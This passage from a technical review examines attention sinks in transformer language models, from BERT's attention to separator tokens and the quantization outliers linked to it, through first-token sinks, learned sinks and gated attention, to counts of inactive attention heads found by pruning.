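If attention to SEP is a no-op, changing it slightly should not affect BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's word-prediction loss with respect to each attention weight. For attention to SEP, the gradients became very small from layer 5 onwards, which is also where attention to SEP becomes high.

This gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but in a working head, any attention taken off the separator must go to other tokens. In the three-token head described earlier, with weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, lowering only the first weight by 0.1 changes the output by 0.002. Redistributing that 0.1 to the other two tokens, in proportion to their weights, changes the output by 0.24, about 120 times as much. The gradient test therefore does not show whether BERT must put heavy weight on SEP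 to keep attention off other words.

It also does not settle why the gradients are small. With L for the loss, α for the attention weight, v for the separator's value vector and o for the head's output, the gradient is

∂L/∂α = v · ∂L/∂o

The gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight on [SEP] is near zero if [SEP]'s value vector is short, in which case the head's update would have almost no effect, but also if the vector is long and later layers happen to be insensitive to it. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes in attention, here on a single task.

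Gradient-based scores can also make the separator look more important than it is. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied three BERT-based models that rank search results. They scored components by adding up gradients along a path from a partly blank input to the real one. In two of the models, information passing from the search query into a separator scored as important, but the feed-forward layers that would have to process it at the separator's position scored low. Vast and colleagues concluded that the information the separators receive does not matter and that they probably serve as attention sinks. The first conclusion is better supported, because whether a separator is a sink depends on how other tokens attend to it rather than on the information it receives.

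### Weights multiplied by vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the separator's contribution directly, using the length of its projected value vector multiplied by its attention weight:

‖α f(x)‖

The gradient with respect to the attention weight α reflects the value vector but not the size of the weight. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that gradients with respect to a token's vector reflect the weight but not the vector's length. Their own measure includes both the weight and the length.

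In 992 Wikipedia passages supplied by Clark and colleagues, SEP, CLS and punctuation received their familiar large shares of attention weight, but their contributions, measured by ‖α f(x)‖, were generally small. For SEP, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so f(x) tended to be shorter where SEP received more attention. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

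In BERT's middle layers, most of the attention heads' output comes from tokens other than separators, even though most of their attention goes to separators. An attention map of these layers is therefore misleading about what they do.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words tend to have shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. SEP is the 28th most common of about 30,000 tokens, so its vectors might be short for that reason alone. But frequency cannot explain why they are especially short where attention is heaviest.

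Kobayashi and colleagues also tested vector length on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each English word with its German source. In the best layer, the error rate against human annotations was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using vector length, ‖α f(x)‖. As in BERT, a special token (here the one that ends a sentence) tended to receive heavy weights but had short vectors.

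The evidence on CLS is less consistent. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, used the fact that many sets of weights give the same output when a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, which is 64 in BERT-base. They split the attention matrix A into two parts, using the matrix V of value vectors:

AV = (A∥ + A⊥)V = A⊥V

The part A∥ has no effect because its product with V is zero. The rest, A⊥, is the "effective attention". In BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks, CLS remained prominent in the effective attention, but SEP and punctuation generally did not.

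This conflicts with the small contribution that Kobayashi and colleagues found for CLS, possibly because they used BERT before any task-specific training, whereas Sun and Marasović studied models trained to give their answers through CLS. The methods also treat the length of value vectors differently, since a very short value vector keeps its full effective attention if it points in a direction that no other token's vector shares. Vast and colleagues found that information about relevance reached CLS only in the final layers of their search models, and suggest that CLS may serve as a no-op before then. The no-op interpretation is therefore better supported for SEP than for CLS.

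### No-ops and low-precision models

These measurements don't explain why training produces the pattern. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) proposed a reason while addressing a problem with quantization. Quantizing a model means storing its numbers at low precision, often as 8-bit integers, so that it needs less memory and computation to run. Eight bits allow only 256 levels, which must cover the whole range of values. If the largest entry is 735, the levels are at least 2.9 apart, and every entry smaller than about 1.4 rounds to zero.

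Bondarenko and colleagues counted outliers, defined as entries more than six standard deviations from the mean, in the outputs of two of BERT's late feed-forward layers. The outliers occurred in only a few dimensions, and more than 97% of them belonged to separators, full stops and commas. An attention head that they linked to these outliers often put nearly all its attention on the same tokens, whose value vectors were small. They chose the head by matching an outlier's dimension to a block of 64 dimensions, but that link is weak because every head reads the entire vector.

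In their explanation, a head should leave some tokens unchanged. It can do so by putting nearly all of its attention on a token with a small value vector. Softmax never gives exactly zero for a finite score, so making the other weights close to zero requires a large gap in scores. In a 128-token passage, if a head puts 99% of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly, that token's score must be 9.4 higher than the others. Each further tenfold cut in the remaining attention adds about 2.3 to the gap.

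Layer normalisation makes this gap harder to produce because it rescales each token's vector between layers. The previous feed-forward layer has to output a very large value for the gap to stay big enough after rescaling. The unwanted weights never reach zero, so training keeps widening the gap and the outliers keep growing.

If this is right, heads that have an easier way to do nothing should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues trained new models with two such alternatives. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside:

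clipped softmax(x) = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

Here γ is zero or slightly negative and ζ is 1 or slightly more. For BERT, γ = −0.025 and ζ = 1 gave the best 8-bit result. These settings turn a weight p into 1.025p − 0.025, so any weight below about 0.024 becomes exactly zero and passes back no gradient, and training stops lowering it. They also make a sink unnecessary. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each weight is about 0.008 and becomes zero.

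The other alternative, gated attention, leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a learned gate:

gated attention(x) = sigmoid(G(x)) ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

G is a small network that computes one number per head from the vector of the token being updated. The sigmoid function turns this number into a gate between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means that the gate multiplies that token's output. In the three-token example, a gate of 0.1 could replace the sink and give almost the same output.

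The table shows the results for BERT-base and for a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a model that predicts the next token. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The largest entry is the average maximum in the attention layers' outputs. All three OPT models were trained with an extra penalty on layer normalisation's scaling weights, which makes the comparison fair.

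| Model | Attention | Perplexity at 16 bits | Largest entry | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Ordinary | 15.96 | 87.7 | 39.46 |
| OPT | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.22 |
| OPT | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |

Quantization ruined the ordinary BERT but hardly affected the other two. Bondarenko and colleagues also varied γ and ζ separately. When they let BERT's attention weights reach exactly one but not exactly zero, the largest entry stayed at 741 and the 8-bit perplexity was 1,469. When they let the weights reach zero but not one, the largest entry was 20 and the perplexity was 4.55. The explanation predicts this difference because a no-op requires zeros, and the result shows that not every kind of clipping helps.

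Gating worked well on OPT, but clipped softmax barely helped, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, gating reduced the 8-bit perplexity from about 990 to 30, still far above the gated model's 16-bit perplexity of 12.2.

Outliers can also shrink for reasons unrelated to no-ops. The penalty on layer normalisation alone reduced the largest entry in the ordinary OPT from 340 to 88, although its 8-bit perplexity got worse. In an image transformer, an extra normalisation step near the input reduced the largest entry from 359 to 81 and raised 8-bit accuracy from 69.2% to 79.6%. Adding clipped softmax or gating then raised accuracy by at most another 0.2 points. BERT's very poor score at 8 bits also depended on the method used to set the quantizer's range. The ordinary BERT reached a perplexity of about 6.5, even with 6-bit weights, when a different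 method was used for the weights, which indirectly limited the activations too.

The retrained models' attention maps still showed heads performing no-ops, making little or no update to some tokens, but without strong outliers elsewhere in the network. With gating, the attention weights looked quite different because the gate now helped suppress updates. Bondarenko and colleagues based this comparison on example maps and did not measure how much attention still went to separators. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the cause of the outliers than for the cause of the attention pattern.

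### What carried over to larger models

This work is now mainly of historical interest, since BERT-base has only 109 million parameters and, unlike current large language models, does not generate text from left to right. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 200 studies and treat the BERT findings as early observations of attention sinks. Later researchers kept the no-op explanation, the link to outliers, and gating, which Qwen3-Next uses. In large language models, however, the sink is usually the first token rather than a separator.

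The role of the outliers is still disputed. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help to rescale vectors during normalisation, so they are not just a side effect of attention. GPT-OSS has a learned substitute for the sink, which removes attention sinks from its real input tokens, but some positions in its residual stream still have consistently large values. These values should also have disappeared if outliers existed only to help heads do nothing.

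## Attention to the first token in language models

Many language models add a special token called BOS (beginning of sequence) to the front of every text, and this token becomes the main attention sink. In models without BOS, the first ordinary token is usually the main sink.

Because a mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, the first token can attend only to itself, while every other token can attend to it. If the first token is always BOS, its vectors are the same for every text at any given layer, so they contain no information about what follows.

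### How common first-token sinks are

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a measure that Gu and colleagues had proposed. It averages the weight that a head puts on the first token, then counts the heads whose average exceeds a threshold ε:

sink rate = share of heads with (1/T) Σᵢ αᵢ₁ > ε

Here αᵢ₁ is the weight that token i gives to the first token, and T is the number of tokens. The usual threshold is 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 64-token text would average only about 0.07, even including the earliest tokens, which have few others to attend to.

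For the Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8 and used the first 64 tokens of 170 varied texts.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate at ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

These figures are shares of heads, not of attention, although Barbero and colleagues also describe the last one as almost 80% of the attention. If 78.3% of heads each give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention, it receives at least about 63% of the attention overall.

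Small models show the pattern too. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 40-token extracts of prose, mathematics and code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of each extract gave the first token 56% of their attention on average.

### The sink as a volume control

Attending mostly to a sink token keeps a head's output small only if that token's value vector is short. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several models with standard attention, while later tokens have much longer ones.

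The rule that such a sink scales a head's output by one minus its own weight follows from the softmax formula. Let s₁ be the first token's score, and let S be the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all the other tokens in view. The first token's weight is

a = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + S)

The weight of any other token j can be split into two factors:

αⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + S) = [S / (e^(s₁) + S)] × [e^(sⱼ) / S] = (1 − a) βⱼ

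The first factor is the share of attention left over after the sink has taken its part. The second, βⱼ, is the weight that token j would have if the first token were masked, and these weights sum to 1. With v for the value vectors, the head's output is therefore

output = a v₁ + (1 − a) Σ βⱼ vⱼ

This decomposition is exact. When v₁ is near zero, the output is approximately the second term, which is ordinary attention over the other tokens multiplied by 1 − a. The sink therefore scales the other tokens' combined contribution without changing their relative weights, as in the three-token example.

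Fu and colleagues rewrite the volume as

1 − a = sigmoid(log S − s₁)

so it depends on how well the other tokens match the current token's query compared with the sink. Suppose the sink's score is 10 and there are 99 other tokens, all with a score of 0. The volume is 99 / (22,026 + 99), or about 0.4%. If one of those tokens matches the query and scores 13 instead, the volume rises to about 95%, and nearly all of the output comes from that token. No separate switch is needed.

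The sink also needs a higher score when there are more tokens. If its score stayed at 10 and there were 9,999 other tokens with a score of 0, those tokens would together receive 31% of the attention, even though none of them matches. Keeping their share at 0.4% would require a sink score of about 14.6.

### Dropping the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 while working on the generation of very long texts. A model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Ran-Milo (2026) recounts in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that Xiao and colleagues found that performance collapsed once the sink tokens were dropped. Keeping them allowed stable generation far beyond the length of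 the training texts.

The volume formula offers an explanation. Dropping the sink changes a head's output from (1 − a) Σ βⱼ vⱼ to Σ βⱼ vⱼ. If a was 0.99, the output becomes 100 times as long. Heads that added almost nothing to the residual stream now add large vectors, so later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

To measure the damage, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without BOS. In some models, BOS always came first in the training sequence. In others, it only marked the start of each document, so a sequence that began partway through a document did not start with BOS. The table gives the sink rate at the usual threshold of 0.3 and the loss on held-out text, where lower is better. In the last four rows, tokens could attend only to their own document and, where BOS was fixed in first place, to BOS.

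| Use of BOS in training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text alone | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Always first | BOS and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Always first | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| None, separate documents | Text alone | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Start of each document | BOS and text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Start of each document | Text alone | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Always first, separate documents | Text alone | 0.0% | 7.78 |

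A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, and a loss of 7.56 to about 1,900. Removing BOS, which contains no information about the text, therefore severely degraded the predictions of the models that had always seen it in first place. It barely affected the model that had learned to predict text without BOS at the front. In that model, the first ordinary token became the sink in half of the heads.

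The intact models had nearly the same loss with sink rates from 28% to 91%. A model can depend almost totally on its sink, but this dependence is therefore a poor guide to how many sinks a good model needs. That number varies widely with how the developer arranges the training data.

Some recent models select which earlier tokens to attend to, and their selections include the first ones. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI company MiniMax that divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 blocks for each token to attend to. Early versions had a rule that always included the first block. When Lai and colleagues removed the rule, the selector still gave the first block a high probability in all layers and heads, and the model's results hardly changed.

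### An apostrophe head in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues give an example of the volume control from an attention head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise the head attends to BOS. Of the tokens in their example, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

The head therefore works like an if-else statement. After an apostrophe, it copies a long vector at nearly full strength, and everywhere else it performs a no-op. Because apostrophes are rare, a count of the head's attention over a whole text would show mostly BOS and obscure the head's only function.

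Barbero and colleagues inferred this from the attention map and the lengths of the value vectors, without a removal test. The evidence that the head writes little to most tokens is good, because a large weight on a very short vector must produce a small output. It is less clear what later layers do with the vector the head writes after an apostrophe.

Other heads appear to respond to the type of text rather than to one character. Ran-Milo cites a head that Guo and colleagues described in Llama 2 7B. It has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text.

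### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo turned this behaviour into a task and proved that softmax attention cannot perform it without a sink. Each input starts with BOS, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is marked as the trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger, including the trigger but not BOS, and zero at every other position. For example, if the input is BOS, A, B, C, D and C is the trigger, the correct output is (A + B + C)/3 at C and zero elsewhere.

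Each token also has an indicator that marks it as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The model is judged by its largest error over all inputs and positions, so it must be accurate on all of them to do well.

For one layer with one head, the theorem is that for any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every softmax model with an error of at most η puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, on at least a 1 − δ share of inputs. As the error approaches zero, the weight on BOS must approach 1.

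The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the head keeps a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at some quiet position. Its output there must still be close to zero, and Ran-Milo uses short inputs to show that the tokens' contributions cannot cancel out. The value matrix must therefore turn many ordinary tokens into nearly zero vectors. But the same matrix must also pass on those tokens' content when the trigger appears. Two inputs that differ only in one of those tokens would then give nearly the same output at the trigger, although their correct outputs differ.

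The result is much weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must put nearly all of its attention on BOS at one or more non-trigger positions, but the theorem does not specify which layer or position. Ran-Milo's trained models are consistent with this. In one with four layers of four heads each, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention, while other heads had strong sinks.

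ReLU attention escapes the theorem because its weights do not have to sum to 1. It replaces softmax with

αᵢⱼ = max(0, sᵢⱼ) / nᵢ

where sᵢⱼ is the score and nᵢ is the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS. If every score at a quiet position is zero or negative, all the weights are zero, and so is the output. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no attention to BOS at non-trigger positions. Trained ReLU models reached comparable accuracy, and none of them developed a sink.

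The theorem covers stacks of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers. A full transformer has other ways to cancel an unwanted output, so the proof does not show that any particular sink in a language model is necessary. Ran-Milo's experiments included residual connections and several heads per layer, and sinks still formed. The one-layer result also reasonably describes a single head like the one in Gemma, which uses the same value matrix in its quiet and active states.

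Ran-Milo concludes from this that pushing attention away from BOS while keeping the softmax may damage the no-op, or the model may recreate the sink on another token or in another layer.

### Sinks and over-mixing

The no-op account concerns a single head, whereas Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks benefit the whole network by preventing over-mixing. Attention updates each token's vector using an average over other tokens. After many rounds of averaging, the vectors can become so similar that the model has trouble telling them apart. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to brushing dollops of paint together into a single colour. Residual connections slow the process because each token keeps its own vector and adds the average to it. A sink slows it further by making that average smaller.

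Barbero and colleagues support this with a bound on how much a small change to token i at the input can alter token j at the output. For each route through the layers from i to j, they multiply the attention weights along it, and the bound adds up these products. Attention that goes to a sink is unavailable to these routes, which lowers the bound. The bound rises with more layers, more heads and longer texts, so they expected larger models and models trained on longer texts to have stronger sinks.

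To test the idea, they gave Gemma 7B a passage about Shakespeare, changed "the greatest writer" to "the best writer", and compared every token's vector at every layer across the two versions. The change stayed fairly contained with BOS in place but spread much more strongly to other tokens without it. The attention maps were also smoother without BOS. In a separate test with sums of increasing length, the tokens' final vectors stayed further apart when BOS was present.

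The experiment shows that Gemma mixes its tokens much more without BOS, as the volume formula predicts, since hiding the sink multiplies every other weight in the head by 1 / (1 − a). The result is weaker evidence that training produces sinks because mixing is harmful. Deleting BOS also puts the model in a state that may never have occurred in training, and in Barbero and colleagues' own small models the deletion was enough to destroy performance. A model that has broken down may mix its tokens badly for many reasons.

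Lower sensitivity can also be a bad sign. Lee describes the opposite problem, over-squashing, in which one vector has to hold so much information that distant inputs no longer affect it. Researchers diagnose over-squashing by low values of the same measure. A smaller bound on sensitivity could therefore mean either that tokens stay distinct or that the model cannot use its context.

The predictions about size and length came true. The sink rate rises with size in the Llama 3.1 models, but there are only three of them, and they differ in depth, width and number of heads at once. The experiment on length is better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on 5 billion tokens each, with different context lengths. There were almost no sinks at a context length of 128 and many more at longer lengths, while the final losses were similar.

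However, the no-op account predicts the same trend. A head needs a higher sink score to stay inactive among 10,000 tokens than among 100, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Barbero and colleagues tested all the models on short texts, where a higher sink score directly puts more weight on the first token. The two accounts are also compatible, because a head that performs a no-op does not mix information between tokens. The evidence so far does not show which benefit leads models to learn sinks during training, or whether the distinction matters.

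### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues asked how a head comes to give the first token such a high score. In GPT-2, every query includes a learned constant, the query bias. Every attention score therefore includes the dot product of this bias with the key of the token being attended to, and this term is the same whichever token is attending. If the first token's key is well aligned with the bias, every token will tend to attend to it.

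GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. The first feed-forward layer transforms the vector for position one into a signal with a few outlier entries. The key matrices in later layers then turn that signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. Keys at all other positions have negative alignment with the query bias.

They then altered one part at a time and measured the average attention to the first token.

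| Intervention | Attention to the first token | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Swap the transformed signals of positions one and two | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
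| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the outliers | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The effect depends almost entirely on the first word's position, not on which word it is. Comparing the two swaps shows that later layers respond to the transformed signal and not to the position vector itself. The random columns are a weaker control because they read entries of ordinary size, so zeroing them should have less effect than zeroing the columns that read the largest entries. No single change removed the sink completely, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that other parts of the model contribute.

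None of these parts is essential to sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to transformers that develop sinks without query biases, without feed-forward layers and even without position encodings. A method that removes the sink by editing the query bias would not work on the many models that don't have one.

Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how GPT-2 implements a sink, but they say explicitly that they do not explain how the sink benefits the model. They measured attention, not how well GPT-2 predicts text. The explanation based on position and bias therefore does not compete with explanations of why sinks exist. Many architectures arrive at the same pattern by different routes, which suggests that it is useful, and the no-op and over-mixing accounts each offer a reason.

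### Summaries in the first token

When a left-to-right model starts every input with the same token, that token can't hold a summary of the input for the others to read, even if it receives most of the attention. The mask stops it from seeing the text that follows. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, confirmed that the token's vector hardly varies between inputs in two vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

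Fu and colleagues showed with their zeroing test that some heads in Qwen3-8B use the first token's value vector. But if every prompt begins with the same token, that vector is constant, so a head can use it as a fixed offset but not as a summary of the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues then changed what the sink contains. They altered the attention mask at one chosen layer so that BOS could attend to the whole prompt while the model processed it, and left the rest of the mask unchanged. Other tokens could then get this information from BOS in later layers. To check that BOS now held information about its own prompt, they tried to identify which of 500 inputs its vector came from. At the best layer, they succeeded 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 0.2%.

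The models also answered more questions correctly. In the four vision-language models, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. Of two text-only models, Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.6 points and Gemma 3 12B gained 1.4. The smallest gain, from 73.98% to 74.27%, is well within the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data. They mention an earlier method, OutRo, whose developers found that relaxing the mask alone brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

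The improvement may come from increased attention to the prompt rather than from the summary, because the change also made BOS a weaker sink. However, the size of that shift does not match the gains well. Attention to BOS fell by only 2 points in Llama, which gained the most, and by 52 points in Qwen3-VL, which gained 1.4. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Giving BOS the summary of a different prompt would help separate them, since it would weaken the sink without supplying the right information.

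This work is good evidence that later tokens can use information placed in the sink, but not that sinks normally carry information. In some vision transformers, by contrast, every token can attend to the whole image, and a sink can gather information from it.

### Models with an explicit alternative

If the first token serves as a volume control, a model with a purpose-built one should not need it. Two designs are now in wide use. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a learned sink in each head. This is a single number b that competes in the softmax but has no value vector:

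αⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (Σ e^(s) + e^b)

The weights on the real tokens can therefore sum to much less than 1, and the remaining weight has no effect. Qiu and colleagues proposed gated attention for large language models in 2025, and Qwen3-Next uses it. It gives each head a gate much like the one Bondarenko and colleagues had tried in BERT and OPT.

Fu and colleagues show that all three kinds of attention contain a volume of the same form. In the table, S is the sum of e^s over every token except a first-token sink, x is the current token's vector, and w is a learned vector.

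| Attention | Volume | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a first-token sink | sigmoid(log S − s₁) | How well other tokens match the query, against a threshold that varies with the current token |
| Learned sink | sigmoid(log S − b) | How well tokens match the query, against a threshold fixed for each head |
| Gated | sigmoid(w · x) | The current token alone |

Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in attention maps of GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. They argue that in models with the usual sink, queries have to stay close to the first token's key and the other keys have to stay away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish between the other tokens. As evidence, they present two-dimensional projections of the queries and keys, which show the separation clearly but do not measure how much room is lost.

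For a direct comparison, they trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with each kind of attention. The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Model size | Ordinary | Learned sink | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| 1 billion | 42.6 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| 2 billion | 45.5 | 46.4 | 46.3 |

Both alternatives did slightly better than ordinary attention at every size, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence. At 1 billion parameters, the learned sink's whole advantage comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and at 0.6 billion the gated model predicted held-out text slightly worse than the ordinary one. The comparison does establish that these models lose nothing when they get another way to keep a head's output near zero. This supports the no-op account, but it is equally compatible with over-mixing, because a closed gate also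 prevents mixing.

However, a learned sink does not always replace the first token. Lai and colleagues added one to each head of a trial model with 10.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them active for each token. The learned sink absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on text from four agent benchmarks did not improve consistently, so MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design. Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has learned sinks.

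Ran-Milo's theorem does not explain why some attention to the first token remains in models with a learned sink. The theorem extends to any attention mechanism in which the weights on real tokens always sum to at least some fixed positive amount, but a learned sink removes that guarantee. The attention may remain because the learned sink's score, b, is the same for every token, whereas the first token's score depends on the query. A head whose output should be smaller for some tokens than for others could use the first token to adjust it, but could not do so with b alone.

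In such heads, the strength of the output depends on both sinks. If the learned sink takes 20% of the attention and the first token takes 70%, the output is at about a tenth of full strength, provided the first token's value vector is near zero. Counting only the learned sink would give an estimate of 80%.

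## How many attention heads are inactive

A head that attends mostly to a sink with a very short value vector adds little to the residual stream, so removing it should do little harm. The number of heads that can be removed depends on the test. Researchers could zero about 12% of a language model's heads on average with almost no loss of accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam, and about 21% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token identified fewer than half as many.

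### Pruning studies from 2019

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned attention heads from an English-to-French translation model. They zeroed, one at a time, the 96 heads that let tokens attend to one another in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and 4 of those raised it.

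Hardly any of the encoder's heads mattered when removed alone, but when Michel and colleagues kept only a fifth of them, BLEU fell to about 30. Across the whole translation model, they could remove about 20% of heads before quality noticeably suffered, and in a BERT model trained to compare sentences, about 40%. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. They describe a head that passes the single-removal test as "redundant given the rest of the model", which is accurate because two heads that do the same essential job would both pass.

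Some layers needed several heads. In the decoder's last layer, keeping only the best head for attention to the source sentence lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, while the same change in most other layers had little effect.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads by letting the model adapt. They gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model a gate, and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates:

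loss = translation loss + λ Σ P(gate is open)

A larger λ closes more gates. On one dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film and television subtitles, removing all but four lowered it by 0.25.

These figures don't show that 38 heads were inactive before pruning, because the rest of the encoder kept learning while the gates closed. Voita and colleagues saw functions "drift" to the surviving heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The researchers had frozen the decoder to stop functions from moving there.

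The surplus heads may also have helped earlier in training. Voita and colleagues pruned heads from a model's encoder and decoder until 26 of 144 were left. The pruned model scored 28.90, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored only 28.41.

### A head that works on code but not on Wikipedia

Pruning keeps or removes a head for all inputs, which can be misleading when the head matters only for some of them. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* with head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B, the head mentioned earlier that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text. When they set its value vectors to zero, the model's prediction loss hardly changed on Wikipedia text but rose substantially on text from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code. Testing the head only on Wikipedia could therefore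 have led to pruning a head that helps the model predict code.

Guo and colleagues chose this head because its switching condition is easy to describe. They report similar behaviour in many other heads whose switching conditions are less obvious.

A head can also switch on and off within a single text. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer, with one attention head and one feed-forward layer, on sequences drawn from 64 characters. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. After any other character, the next one followed fixed probabilities that the feed-forward layer could learn without information from earlier characters. Zeroing the head made predictions after the triggers worse than random guessing and left the rest unaffected. Zeroing the feed-forward layer instead made predictions after the other characters nearly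 random, while copying still worked much better than chance.

Whether a head is inactive therefore depends on the input as well as the head, so a count of inactive heads has to be an average over a specified set of inputs.

### Zeroing heads afresh on every input

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues counted inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, they scored every head, used a threshold to class heads as inactive, zeroed those heads, and let the model answer. They restored all heads before the next prompt, so the set of zeroed heads could differ between prompts.

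They used six basic scores. In the table, N is the number of tokens, αᵢ₁ is the weight that token i gives to the first token, v is a value vector, and o is a head's output before the output projection.

| Score | Definition | Suggests an inactive head when |
|---|---|---|
| First-token weight | (1/N) Σ αᵢ₁ | high |
| Entropy of attention | average over i of −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ | low |
| Length of first value vector | ‖v₁‖ | low |
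| Average value length | (1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ‖ | low |
| Length of last output | ‖o_N‖ | low |
| Average output length | (1/N) Σ ‖oᵢ‖ | low |

Entropy is low when each token concentrates its attention on a few others, wherever they are. Each score also has a relative version, which is the score divided by its average across the heads in the same layer, for a total of twelve scores.

For each score, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried seven thresholds, aiming to zero between 0% and 30% of heads, and compared the results with zeroing heads at random. They recorded the largest share of heads they could zero using each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. They used MMLU as the main benchmark and repeated the test on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

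| Benchmark | Heads zeroed using first-token weight | Heads zeroed using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |

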